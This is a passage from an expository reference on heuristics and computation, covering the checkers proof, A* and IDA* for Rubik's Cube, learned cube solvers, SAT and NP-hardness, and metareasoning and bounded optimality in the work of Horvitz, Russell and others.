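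Larger networks do not always give better heuristics. In checkers, Neumann and Gros found that playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Checkers games tend to end in a small set of similar positions, so these come up unusually often in training. The larger networks seem to have become better at these positions and worse at the early ones, which matter more.

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. They had begun the project in 1989. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the proof took only about 10¹⁴ calculations. The team worked backward from the end of the game to build tables of results for every position with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forward from the start until each line reached a result in the tables.

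Much of the saving comes from the logic of the proof. To prove that a player can at least draw, one needs to find only one good move at each of that player's turns, but must consider every possible reply. The player's other moves can be ignored, just as alpha-beta pruning can ignore a branch once it has found a better one.

Heuristics helped find the single good move. Chinook, the checkers program built by Schaeffer's group, scored positions with an ordinary evaluation function, and the solver used these scores to decide what to examine first. The solver could provisionally treat a very high or low score as a win or a loss, which let it sketch a proof before filling in the details. Later it replaced every provisional result with a proven one. A misleading score could therefore waste months of computing but not make the final result wrong. With enough compute to examine all 5 × 10²⁰ positions,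 the group could have proved that checkers is a draw without using Chinook's scores.

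## Rubik's Cube and satisfiability: what heuristics do about exponential growth

Chinook's scores saved the checkers team computing time without affecting the result they proved. Some heuristics for Rubik's Cube also save computing time, and the solution they lead to is still provably the shortest. The cube involves no opponent or chance, so the exact calculation is a search for the shortest sequence of turns that solves a given scramble.

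Each turn rotates one of six faces by 90 degrees in either direction or by 180 degrees, so there are 18 possible turns. After the first turn, only about 13.3 of them are worth trying on average, because some are redundant, such as turning the same face again. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. *Solving Large Rubik's Cubes within a Factor of 2.37+o(1) of Optimal* (Mrzyglocki, Rokicki and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier calculation that no position needs more than 20 turns. A typical scramble needs 18, and there are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ sequences of 18 turns worth trying. A machine that tried a billion sequences a second would need nearly 8,000 years to try them all.

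### A* and IDA*

The standard way to shorten such a search is an algorithm called A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. For every position s that it reaches, A* calculates

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the number of turns made so far and h(s) is an estimate of the number still needed. A* keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the one with the lowest f and adds that position's neighbors to the list. The search ends when the position it takes is the solved cube.

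A* always finds a shortest solution if h is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true distance, as Felner, Meshulam and colleagues note in *Compressing Pattern Databases*. To see why, suppose A* were about to return a 21-turn solution when a 19-turn solution exists. Some position on the 19-turn route would still be on the list. Its f would be at most 19, because the turns made so far and the turns still needed add up to 19, and h is no larger than the number still needed. A* would therefore explore that position before accepting the longer solution.

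An admissible heuristic only saves computation, so an estimate that is far too low slows the search without making the solution longer. Even if h is zero everywhere, A* works outward from the scramble and returns a shortest solution, given enough time and memory.

A* usually runs out of memory first, because it stores every position it reaches. Korf (1985) introduced a version that avoids this, called iterative deepening A* (IDA*). It follows one sequence of moves at a time and turns back as soon as f exceeds a limit. The limit starts at the estimate for the scramble. If the search finds no solution, IDA* raises the limit to the lowest f that exceeded it and starts again. It stores only the sequence it is currently following, and since it never skips a limit at which a solution could exist, the first solution it finds is a shortest one.

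Starting again wastes little work on the cube, because each search is about 13 times larger than the one before, so all the earlier searches together add only about 8% to the last. At the time, Korf's algorithm was the only one known that could find shortest solutions to random instances of the Fifteen Puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide around a 4×4 frame.

### Estimates from easier problems

Dropping some of a problem's constraints, a method called relaxation, can give an admissible estimate. Suppose the exit of a maze is three squares east of the start, but a wall makes the shortest route five moves long. Without walls the trip would take three moves, so h is 3 at the start. The square two moves west of the start is five squares from the exit, so its f is 2 + 5 = 7. A* finds the five-move route before it explores that square.

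If h could be too high, this guarantee would fail. Suppose the maze also has a seven-move route, and h is wrongly 8 for the first square of the five-move route. Then f is 9 for that square, and A* returns the seven-move route without searching beyond that square.

Relaxation avoids this because every route through the real maze is also a route through the maze without walls, so the shortest route without walls cannot be longer than the shortest real one. The relaxed problem also has to be much easier than the original, or solving it would take as long as the search it is meant to shorten. In the maze, solving the relaxed problem takes two subtractions. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has suggested that general-purpose problem solvers get many of their heuristics from relaxation.

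One can estimate how many turns a cube needs by considering only its eight corner pieces. The corners have 88,179,840 arrangements, few enough for a computer to work backward from the solved cube and store the exact number of turns each arrangement needs. Solving the whole cube takes at least as many turns as solving its corners, so the stored number is an admissible estimate. In *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, Korf (1997) used such tables to find the first optimal solutions to random scrambles, with a median length of 18 turns.

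Korf used one table for the corners and two for the edges, with each edge table covering six of the twelve edge pieces. The estimate is the largest of the three numbers. Their sum would give a higher estimate, but it could exceed the true distance because a single turn moves both corners and edges and could be counted more than once. According to a course page from TU Berlin, each entry fits in half a byte. The three tables therefore take only about 87 megabytes, and a program can build them once and use them for every later scramble. Like endgame tables in chess, they amortize computation, but they store distances for an easier problem than the one the program has to solve.

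Bigger tables give better estimates, which reduce the search. Korf hypothesized that the number of positions searched times the number of entries stored equals the number of positions in the puzzle. With about 173 million entries, this predicts a search of roughly 250 billion positions per scramble, and doubling the entries should halve it. Compression can fit a larger table into the same memory. Neighboring entries tend to be similar, so a program can store one number for a whole group, and the estimate remains admissible if that number is the smallest in the group. Felner and colleagues used this method to cut search time by up to a factor of about 1,000 on sliding-tile puzzles and a version of the Towers of Hanoi, without using more memory.

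### A shallower search that grows just as fast

One might expect a good estimate to reduce the number of branches at each step, and with it the rate of exponential growth. Korf, Reid and Edelkamp (2001), in *Time complexity of iterative-deepening-A*, showed that in puzzles like this it doesn't. Their argument is short if every position has b successors. There are then bⁱ positions at depth i. With a limit of d, IDA* explores a position at depth i only if its estimate is d − i or less. Let P(x) be the share of positions whose estimate is x or less. The number explored is

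Σ bⁱ × P(d − i) = bᵈ × Σ P(j) / bʲ

where i runs from 0 to d, and j stands for d − i. Once d is larger than the highest estimate, the sum on the right hardly changes as d grows. The heuristic therefore divides the work by a nearly constant factor, which is the same as making the search shallower by a fixed number of turns.

Suppose half of all positions have an estimate of 8 and the other half 9. With a branching factor of 13.35, the sum is about 1 / 1.7 billion, equivalent to searching 8.2 turns less deeply. The search time for an 18-turn scramble falls from 8,000 years to a little over two minutes. But a 19-turn scramble takes 13 times as long, about half an hour, and a 20-turn scramble takes seven hours. A 25-turn puzzle with the same branching factor and estimates would take more than 300 years.

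With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta pruning halves the exponent however deep the search goes. An estimate for the Rubik's Cube could do the same only if it became more accurate as solutions got longer. This limits what a fixed table can do, which is why a heuristic can reduce the search by a factor of a billion and still leave slightly larger problems out of reach.

### Learned estimates

Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*, say that exact solvers based on pattern databases do not currently scale to the 4×4×4 cube, and that the databases can take hundreds of gigabytes even for smaller problems. A neural network can estimate distances without such a database, but its estimates can be too high, so the solver can no longer guarantee a shortest solution.

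DeepCubeA (2019) was the best-known early solver of this kind. It learned a distance estimate by reinforcement learning and used it in a variant of A*. According to *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues, 2025), it found a shortest solution for 60.3% of 1,000 test scrambles. Its solutions averaged 21.50 turns, while the shortest possible averaged 20.64. Throughout this comparison, a half turn counts as two turns.

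CayleyPy, the solver built by Chervov and colleagues, generates its own training data by making random turns from a solved cube. It trains a network to predict how many turns led to each position. Positions that take more random turns to reach tend to be farther from solved, although the number of turns isn't the shortest distance, because a random walk may take an indirect route. The solver then runs a beam search, which keeps only the W most promising positions at each depth.

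With W at 262,144 (2¹⁸), a network of 4 million parameters found a shortest solution to 75.4% of the same scrambles. With W at about 16.8 million (2²⁴), it reached 97.3%. Taking the best answer from 26 separately trained networks raised this to 98.4%, or all but 16 scrambles. A much simpler network with 0.34 million parameters reached 90.4% at the larger width, so a 64-fold increase in search more than compensated for having a twelfth of the parameters. Training on more than about 8 billion positions helped little, while widening the search kept shortening the solutions.

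CayleyPy also solved the 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes. For every scramble, it found a shorter solution than the best from more than 1,000 teams in a 2023 competition. Its solutions averaged 46.5 turns against 53.5 on the 4×4×4, and 92.2 against 96.6 on the 5×5×5. Nobody knows how close its solutions are to the shortest possible.

Morozov and colleagues trained their network to choose turns directly, with a penalty on long routes. They compared it with CayleyPy at equal beam widths on the 3×3×3 cube.

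| Beam width | CayleyPy, average turns | Morozov and colleagues, average turns |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | solved only 68.7% | 25.33 |
| 512 | 24.34 | 23.49 |
| 4,096 | 22.44 | 22.42 |
| 32,768 | 21.61 | 21.61 |
| 262,144 | 21.15 | 21.20 |

The better heuristic helps a great deal when the search is narrow but not when it is wide. On the cube, both solvers come within a turn or so of the shortest possible solutions, which leaves little for a better heuristic to gain. If the beam were wide enough to hold every position, the search would need no network, because it would work outward until it reached the solved cube. Chess programs are still far from perfect play, and in Braun's chess matches, ten times more search barely reduced the stronger network's lead.

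The two solvers use different amounts of compute at the same width, though. CayleyPy runs its network on all 12 neighbors of each position, while the newer solver runs its larger network only once per position. At the greatest width, the newer solver took 1.74 seconds per scramble, compared with 6.19 for CayleyPy. On the 4×4×4 cube, it solved every test scramble with a width of 4,096, while CayleyPy needed a width of 262,144. At the greatest width tested, CayleyPy's solutions were again slightly shorter, at 53.5 turns compared with 53.9, but it took more than six times as long to find them.

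### Satisfiability and NP-hardness

The 3×3×3 cube is hard in practice but not strictly intractable, because it has a fixed number of positions and a big enough table could hold a solution for every one. Intractability concerns how work grows with the size of the input, and the cube becomes intractable when its size can vary. Mrzyglocki and colleagues cite a proof that finding a shortest solution to an n×n×n cube is NP-complete. This means that deciding whether k turns are enough is NP-hard and that a "yes" is easy to verify.

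Computer scientists usually explain these terms with the problem of Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Suppose an installer has to decide which software packages to put on a computer. Packages A and C together require D, C requires E, and D and E cannot be installed together. If each letter is true when its package is installed, these rules become

(¬A ∨ ¬C ∨ D) ∧ (¬C ∨ E) ∧ (¬D ∨ ¬E)

where ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Each bracket is a clause, and an assignment of true or false to the letters satisfies the formula if it makes at least one item in every clause true. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment does.

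A formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, but checking any one of them takes a single pass through the clauses. SAT therefore belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP can be translated into SAT in polynomial time, so a fast exact algorithm for SAT would solve all of them. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in this way. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have polynomial-time algorithms, and the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no such algorithms is written P ≠ NP.

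To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* illustrates this with a parent who has to plan a difficult schedule and a child who likes coloring maps with three crayons so that no neighboring areas match. If the parent can easily turn the schedule into a map, and the finished coloring back into a schedule, then coloring maps must be at least as hard as scheduling, because any method for coloring the maps would also solve the scheduling problem.

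### How satisfiability solvers work

Despite Cook's result, engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check circuit designs and software, often on formulas with a million or more variables. Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which combines guessing with deduction.

In the example, the solver might first guess that A is true, which forces nothing yet. It then guesses that an unrelated package B is true, and then that C is true. Now the first clause forces D to be true, the second forces E to be true, and the third is violated. The solver traces the conflict back through the forced values and finds that A and C caused it, not B. It adds a new clause, (¬A ∨ ¬C), goes back to the point where it had guessed only A, and sets C to false.

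A solver that didn't learn clauses would undo only its last guess. If it had made guesses about 20 unrelated packages between A and C, it might run into the same conflict for each of their 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. The learned clause prevents all of these repeats. It follows from the original clauses, so adding it never removes a valid solution.

A heuristic determines the order of the guesses. A common one gives each variable a score that rises whenever the variable is involved in a conflict and fades over time. The solver picks the variable with the highest score, which keeps it working on the part of the formula that has recently caused conflicts. Solvers also restart often in case an early guess was bad, but they keep the learned clauses and the scores.

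These heuristics work well on industrial formulas mainly because they have structure. In a circuit, a few inputs determine the values on thousands of wires, so a few good guesses can force most of the variables. Most clauses also connect components that are close together, so a conflict usually has a small, local cause and produces a short clause that rules out many assignments. Random formulas lack this structure. With three variables in each clause and about 4.3 clauses per variable, even a few hundred variables can be too many for this kind of solver.

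Clause learning solves many useful cases quickly, but it still takes exponential time on some formulas, even highly regular ones. One such formula states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes, one to a hole. This is obviously unsatisfiable, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest proof of that, using only the kind of deduction clause learning relies on, grows exponentially with n.

A solver of this type never gives a wrong answer if it finishes, but it might not finish in a reasonable time. Beam search stops within a predictable time but may miss the best solution or fail to find one. Unless P = NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem can be both exact and polynomial-time on every input.

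### What a fast heuristic cannot compute

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if a function is NP-hard, a heuristic for it that is always fast must give the wrong output on infinitely many inputs. If it were wrong on only finitely many, adding a lookup table of corrections would turn it into a fast exact algorithm.

The same kind of reasoning rules out two natural ways around the result. One is to collect several heuristics so that, for any input, at least one is right. For SAT, a program could run them all on a formula and check each assignment they produced. If at least one heuristic succeeded on any given satisfiable formula, the program would solve SAT in polynomial time. Therefore, no finite collection of fast heuristics can be enough.

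The other is to settle for an answer that is always close to the right one. Suppose a fast heuristic always produced an assignment that differed from a satisfying one in at most three variables. With 1,000 variables, there are only about 166 million ways to change up to three of them. A program could check them all and be certain to find a satisfying assignment. The number of changes to check grows only as the cube of the number of variables, so this too would be a fast exact algorithm.

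However, an agent that wants high expected utility needs an answer that is nearly as good as the best one, whether or not it resembles it. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, distinguish these two kinds of approximation and point out that for many NP-hard problems, finding a nearly-as-good answer is also intractable. Large cubes are an exception. Mrzyglocki and colleagues give an algorithm that solves any n×n×n cube in time proportional to the number of stickers, using at most 30.5 n² / log₂ n turns plus a remainder that becomes relatively small as n grows. Almost every scramble needs at least about 12.9 n² / log₂ n turns. On very large cubes, the algorithm's solutions are therefore almost always at most about 2.4 times as long as the shortest ones, even though the two may share no sequence of turns.

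Van Rooij and colleagues use the proofs about f and f_H to criticize a kind of psychological explanation. The proofs are not an objection to using heuristics. A theorist who claims both that people's judgments match f and that a heuristic produces them has made incompatible predictions wherever f and f_H differ. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend revising the description of the ability until it is tractable, for instance by adopting f_H as the description. An engineer whose cube solver averages 21.2 turns instead of 20.6 has no such problem, because nobody claimed that the solver computes the shortest solution.

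Some psychologists reply that evolution or learning did the difficult calculations long ago. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that stored results can cover only a limited number of cases, whereas people can understand sentences and sort collections of objects that nobody has encountered before. This is a good objection to a table of finished answers, but a trained network stores something more general. CayleyPy's training covered about 8 billion positions, a tiny fraction of the 7.4 × 10⁴⁵ positions of a 4×4×4 cube, and the solver still handled new scrambles. It made errors and used a search to help, as one would expect from the proofs.

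### How hard it is to find good heuristics

If people do rely on heuristics that suit their environment, some process must have found those heuristics. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Patricia Rich and colleagues describe evolution's task as a computational problem. The input is a set of situations, a set of possible actions, a measure of how good each action is in each situation, and a class of possible minds. The output is a mind from that class whose actions are good enough on average.

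They prove that the problem is NP-hard for three classes of minds that theorists have designed to be fast. One is a toolbox of simple heuristics that ignore most of the available information. Another is a large collection of specialized modules, each of which receives only part of the information. The third, proposed by resource-rational analysis, is a mind that makes the best trade-off between the quality of its decisions and the computation they require. For each class, the proof translates a known NP-hard puzzle, choosing sets of three items so that every item appears exactly once, into the problem of finding a suitable mind.

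A mind that maximized expected utility by exhaustive search would be hopelessly slow, but evolution could find it easily, because one short program that tries every action and picks the best is enough for every environment. With heuristics, the difficulty lies in finding the method rather than using it. Limited compute still explains why an agent can't calculate the best action, but the process that produced the agent may also have been too limited to find the best heuristic.

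The theorems assume that P differs from NP and that random mutation cannot solve problems that ordinary computation cannot. Most computer scientists believe both. The theorems also assume that the environment can be any that the formal definition allows, and that "evolution finds a good toolbox" means it does so reliably. Evolution could still find one by luck, but *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* compares appealing to luck with explaining 100 tails in a row by saying that a fair coin happened to land that way.

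That companion paper considers toolboxes made of short lists of yes-or-no cues. With ten possible actions and only ten features of the environment to use as cues, there are 4.3 × 10⁴⁵ possible toolboxes. Finding a good one is NP-hard, even when one is guaranteed to exist. The number of toolboxes alone doesn't prove this, since a clever algorithm might not need to examine them all.

Adapting an existing toolbox to a small change in the environment can't always be fast either. Any environment can be built by adding one event, action or situation at a time, so if each adaptation were fast, repeating it would quickly produce a toolbox for the whole environment, which the main theorem rules out. The paper concludes that a small change in the environment can require completely reorganizing the toolbox, so a process that makes only small improvements can get stuck.

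### Restricted inputs, typical cases and modest goals

The most promising reply to all these results is that real agents meet only some of the possible inputs. SAT, for example, is no longer hard if every clause contains at most two variables. Each clause then means "if this is false, that must be true", so a program can guess one value and follow the values it forces without branching. But a restriction that looks helpful may not be. Even with two variables per clause, when no assignment satisfies every clause, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies as many as possible. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore insist that a theorist who relies on a restriction should prove that it makes the problem tractable.

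Sometimes the difficulty depends on one feature of the input rather than its overall size. Suppose an algorithm takes 2ᵏ × n steps, where n is the size of the input and k is, say, the number of conflicting goals. With n at one million and k = 10, it takes about a billion steps, or roughly a second on a fast machine. With k = 60, it would take more than 36 million years. Van Rooij and colleagues compare this to birds, which can fly in ordinary winds but not in every possible storm.

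Industrial SAT formulas show that typical cases can be easy even when nobody has fully described why. An engineer can run the solver and see whether it finishes, but a theory of the mind has more to explain. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* accepts that its hardness results may come from environments that never occur, but asks supporters of the toolbox theory to identify the conditions that rule those environments out. The paper also warns against generalizing from known successes, because researchers choose both the heuristic and the task on which it does well. The same caution applies to the cube. Training one of CayleyPy's networks took under five hours, so finding a good heuristic was feasible there, but the solver had the exact rules and could generate as many examples as it needed.

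Aiming lower does not always make a problem tractable. Van Rooij and colleagues consider a SAT solver that only has to be right at least 51% of the time on every formula, slightly better than a coin toss. The problem would still be intractable under standard assumptions, because one could run the solver many times and take the majority answer, which would almost certainly be correct.

When a solver only has to satisfy a chosen number of clauses, the difficulty depends on that number. Satisfying half of them is easy. Given any assignment and its exact opposite, every clause is true under at least one of the two, so one of them must satisfy at least half the clauses. If every clause has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies seven-eighths of them on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas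 whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

According to the toolbox theorem, finding a toolbox that chooses a satisfactory action in a given share of situations is NP-hard for any fixed share above zero. But low standards are easy to meet in some environments. If there are only two actions and exactly one is satisfactory in each situation, always taking the action that is satisfactory more often succeeds at least half the time, and finding that action only requires counting. With ten actions, at least one of them satisfactory in every situation, the best single action succeeds at least a tenth of the time. The hard cases for standards below a tenth must therefore come from environments with more than ten actions, or with situations in which no action is satisfactory.

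## Agents that count the cost of thinking

Most of the searches in the last two sections ran within limits that people had set in advance, such as 400 simulations a move or a beam of 262,144 positions. An agent on its own has to decide how long to think about each choice. Several theorists have tried to use expected utility to make this decision too, by treating a computation as an action that takes time and may improve the agent's choice. If that works, an agent that uses heuristics may be maximizing expected utility once the time spent thinking is counted.

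### Type II rationality

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1952 that a theory of rational decisions should include the cost of calculating, and that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred" (quoted in Halpern and Pass, 2010, *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*). He later called the ordinary standard, which ignores this cost, type I rationality. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, 1995, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*).

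Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, applied the idea to a program in an intensive-care unit that must decide whether to start a costly treatment. The decision depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition. The program can estimate this probability more precisely by computing for longer, but meanwhile the patient is gasping for breath. Horvitz multiplies the value of the answer by a factor that falls with delay, and stops the computation when the product is highest.

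Horvitz drew his curves without numbers, but invented numbers can show how they work. In this example, simulations give an answer worth 40 after one minute, 80 after five and 90 after ten. A simplified model, which leaves out the less important dependencies, gives an answer worth 60 after one minute and 65 after five. A stored default rule gives an answer worth 30 immediately. The table shows the highest value each method can achieve if each minute of delay removes 5%, 40% or 70% of the remaining value.

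| Method | 5% a minute | 40% a minute | 70% a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 62 | 24 | 12 |
| Simplified model | 57 | 36 | 18 |
| Stored rule | 30 | 30 | 30 |

As the case becomes more urgent, the best method changes from simulation to the simplified model and then to the stored rule. A machine a hundred times faster would finish ten minutes of simulation in six seconds, making simulation the best method in every column. Horvitz required something like this, since he wanted a system to return to the exact answer whenever it had the resources to compute it. His heuristics fit the compute-shortfall explanation because lack of time is the only reason to use them.

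### The value of a computation

To choose between computations, an agent needs to estimate what each one is worth. A computation c may change the agent's estimates of its actions, so its value is

VOC(c) = E[max μ′] − max μ − cost(c)

where max μ is the highest estimate among the actions now, max μ′ is the highest estimate after the computation, and E is the average over the results the computation might have. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, call this quantity the expected value of computation and use it to decide when a medical program should stop thinking.

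Suppose action A is worth 10 and the agent's estimate for action B is 8. A computation would revise B to 3 or 13 with equal chance. If the result is 3, the agent takes A, as it would have done anyway. If the result is 13, it switches to B and gains 3. The computation is therefore worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average, before subtracting its cost. The agent should carry it out if it costs 1, but take A immediately if it costs 2.

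If the computation would revise B to 6 or 10 instead, it is worth nothing, because the agent would learn more about B but B would never beat A. A computation about A can also be valuable. If it would revise A to 4 or 16, the agent would switch to B half the time, gaining 4 each time it does, so the computation is worth 2.

The estimates an agent might hold after a computation, weighted by how likely each one is, average out to its present estimate. If they didn't, the agent could improve its estimate without doing the computation. To decide whether the computation is worth doing, the agent therefore needs to know how far the result is likely to move its estimate, but not what the result will be.

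### Russell and Wefald's game player

Choosing computations in this way is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, built it into MGSS*, a program that played the board game Othello. For each position at the edge of its search tree, the program estimates the value of expanding it, which means generating the moves available there and scoring the results. It carries out the most valuable expansion and repeats this until no expansion is worth the computing time. Then it plays the move with the highest estimated value.

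Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the expected gain from an expansion that affects a move other than the current favorite:

gain = ∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, for x from α upward

Here α is the value of the favorite, and p(x) is the probability density of the other move's value after the expansion. The calculation is the same as for A and B, but with a continuous range of possible revisions instead of two. MGSS* got its probabilities from Othello statistics on how the score of a position's best move tends to compare with the score of the position itself.

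The program skips positions that cannot affect the choice of move whatever their value, much as alpha-beta pruning does. It also skips positions that could affect the choice but probably won't improve it enough to justify the time. This selectivity follows from the value of computation, so nobody had to write a rule telling the program to ignore unpromising moves. Russell and Wefald still had to supply the evaluation function.

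They also had to simplify, so MGSS* values each computation as if it were the last one before the move, which they call the single-step assumption. This can miss useful computations. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is estimated at 8 again. A first computation moves B up or down by 2, and a second moves it up or down by 4. The first is worth nothing alone, since B ends at 6 or 10. But if B ends at 10, the second computation takes it to 6 or 14 and is worth 2. The pair is therefore worth 1 before costs. If each computation costs 0.3 and the agent does the second only when the first raises B, the average cost is 0.45. A program that evaluates the first computation by looking only one step ahead would stop immediately and miss a net gain of 0.55.

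Russell and Wefald themselves showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general. Their program still soundly beat an alpha-beta search that used the same evaluation function, and expanded significantly fewer positions.

MGSS* also simplified the search by generating all the moves from a position at once, even when one reply was enough to show that the position was bad. Russell's 1990 version, MGSS2, generated them one at a time. He set its cost of time so that it would play at least as well as alpha-beta, then compared how many positions each program examined.

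| Opponent | Games won by MGSS2 | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions, MGSS2 | Positions, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, 2 moves deep | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, 6 moves deep | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

In its games against the deeper search, MGSS2 examined about a sixtieth as many positions as its opponent. Eight games are too few to show which program is stronger, but the difference in positions is far too large to be an accident. MGSS2 may not have used less time, however, because it also has to estimate the value of each expansion, and Russell reports no running times. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, alpha-beta and its variants have continued to dominate Othello programs, which suggests that the saving in positions was hard to turn into stronger play.

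### Choosing computations as a decision process

The single-step assumption treats a sequence of computations as separate choices. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, instead describe the whole sequence as a decision process like the search trees at the start of this reference, except that the steps happen inside the agent. The state is the list of results so far. The available actions are to carry out another computation, at a cost of c, or to stop and take the action with the highest estimate. A policy for thinking then has the value

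V = E[max μ at the end − c × N]

where N is the number of computations before stopping. The best policy takes into account that one computation may be useful only because of what it allows the agent to do next. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of computation in this fuller sense, as the gain from a computation followed by the best possible continuation, and *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) uses the same kind of process in a formal theory of how language models might monitor their own reasoning.

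Hay and colleagues prove that whenever a one-step policy computes, the best policy does too. An agent that looks only one step ahead can therefore stop thinking too early but never too late. They also show that giving each option a fixed score is not enough to determine what the agent should think about. Suppose a risky option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and a steady option is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances, and checking either reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the only other option is worth 0, the agent should check the risky option first. Even the steady option's lower value beats the expected values of the other two, so checking it alone would not change the agent's choice. If the other option is worth 1, the agent should check the steady option first, because it would switch to the other option if the steady one turned out to be worth 0.25.

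Monte Carlo tree search usually chooses its simulations differently. One standard rule, UCT, is related to AlphaZero's formula and comes from the study of slot machines, where every pull of a bad machine loses money, whereas simulating a bad move only takes time. Hay and colleagues argue that UCT therefore too rarely simulates moves that currently look poor, and that it provides no rule for when to stop.

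One program for Go on a 9×9 board used a rule based on the value of computation to choose simulations at the first move, and UCT further down the tree. It could also save unused simulations for later turns. Its best result against UCT with the same budget was winning 64% of games, at 10,000 simulations a move. Stopping early and saving simulations helped most at intermediate budgets. With few simulations, stopping early led to bad moves, and with many, the saved simulations added little later. This heuristic for allocating compute thus loses part of its advantage when compute is plentiful, as the compute-shortfall explanation predicts.

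### The regress

All these methods leave out the computation needed to choose which computation to run. If an agent should account for the computation used in thinking about a move, it should also account for the computation used in deciding whether to think about it, and so on. Schwarz raised the same difficulty about choosing how to decide.

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) state the problem formally. Suppose finding the plan π with the highest utility U(π) takes too much computation. The agent might instead maximize U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is a penalty for the computation used to evaluate the plan. But U − C is also a function to maximize, and evaluating it takes computation that C leaves out. Adding a penalty for that computation creates a third function with the same problem. Each new maximization problem is also typically harder than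 the one before.

Working out how long to think can take more computation than the thinking itself. In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent must choose between an option that succeeds half the time and one whose unknown success rate it can investigate by simulation. If each simulation reduces the agent's reward by a thousandth of the value of a success, the best policy never runs more than 247. But to find that policy by working backward, the agent must consider all of the roughly 31,000 combinations of successes and failures it might see. Finding the policy this way is sensible if each simulation takes hours, or if the agent will use the policy many times, but not for a single decision with quick simulations.

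Programs avoid the regress by following a fixed rule at some level, so a theory meant to justify heuristics ends up relying on a heuristic it has not justified. MGSS*, for example, always uses its formula without first calculating whether the formula is worth evaluating. Horvitz notes that limits on this kind of reasoning will have to come from experience or from heuristics.

### The best program for a machine

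Russell and Subramanian's answer is to stop asking the agent to optimize its own thinking. They ask instead which program a designer should install. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and E a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the average utility of what happens when program l runs on M in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

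l* = argmax over l in L of V(l, M, E)

This property is called bounded optimality. The result already reflects the time a program spends thinking, because the world keeps changing while it thinks. A chess program that finds perfect moves but loses on time has a low value. The program also doesn't have to justify its method to itself, so there is no regress inside the agent.

Some program always meets this standard, because a machine with limited memory can run only finitely many programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of about 67 million programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess. No program meets the standard of perfect rationality in chess, because none can find the perfect move before the clock runs out.

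Russell and Subramanian also explain why type II rationality is too demanding when applied to one decision at a time. In a given chess position, the best deliberation is whichever sequence of steps produces the best move before the deadline, and finding that sequence may be harder than finding the move. Bounded optimality spreads the work of choosing how to think over many decisions, because a designer can do that work in advance for the whole range of positions the program will encounter.

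However, the designer still needs compute. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for large sets of programs, and the hardness results on evolution's search for good heuristics suggest a similar difficulty.

### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian analyze a mail-sorting machine to show that a designer can sometimes find the best program. The machine has several neural networks for reading zip codes, each with a known running time and accuracy. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When time runs out, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

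The best program depends on the kind of time pressure. If the arrival time of the next letter is known exactly, the machine should run only the most accurate network that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but the result loses a fixed amount of value every second, it should run only the network with the highest accuracy after subtracting the value lost while it runs.

If the next letter can arrive at any moment, running a list of networks in order may be better than running just one. Suppose the letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds. A fast network takes two seconds and is right 20% of the time, a medium one takes five and is right 50% of the time, and a slow one takes seven and is right 70% of the time. The medium network alone has a 50% chance of finishing before the letter arrives, so its value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the fast network runs first,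 the medium one finishes at seven seconds. The machine uses the fast answer if the letter arrives between two and seven seconds and the medium answer if it arrives later, so the list's value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the fast network were right 30% of the time, the list's value would be 0.30, higher than that of any single network.

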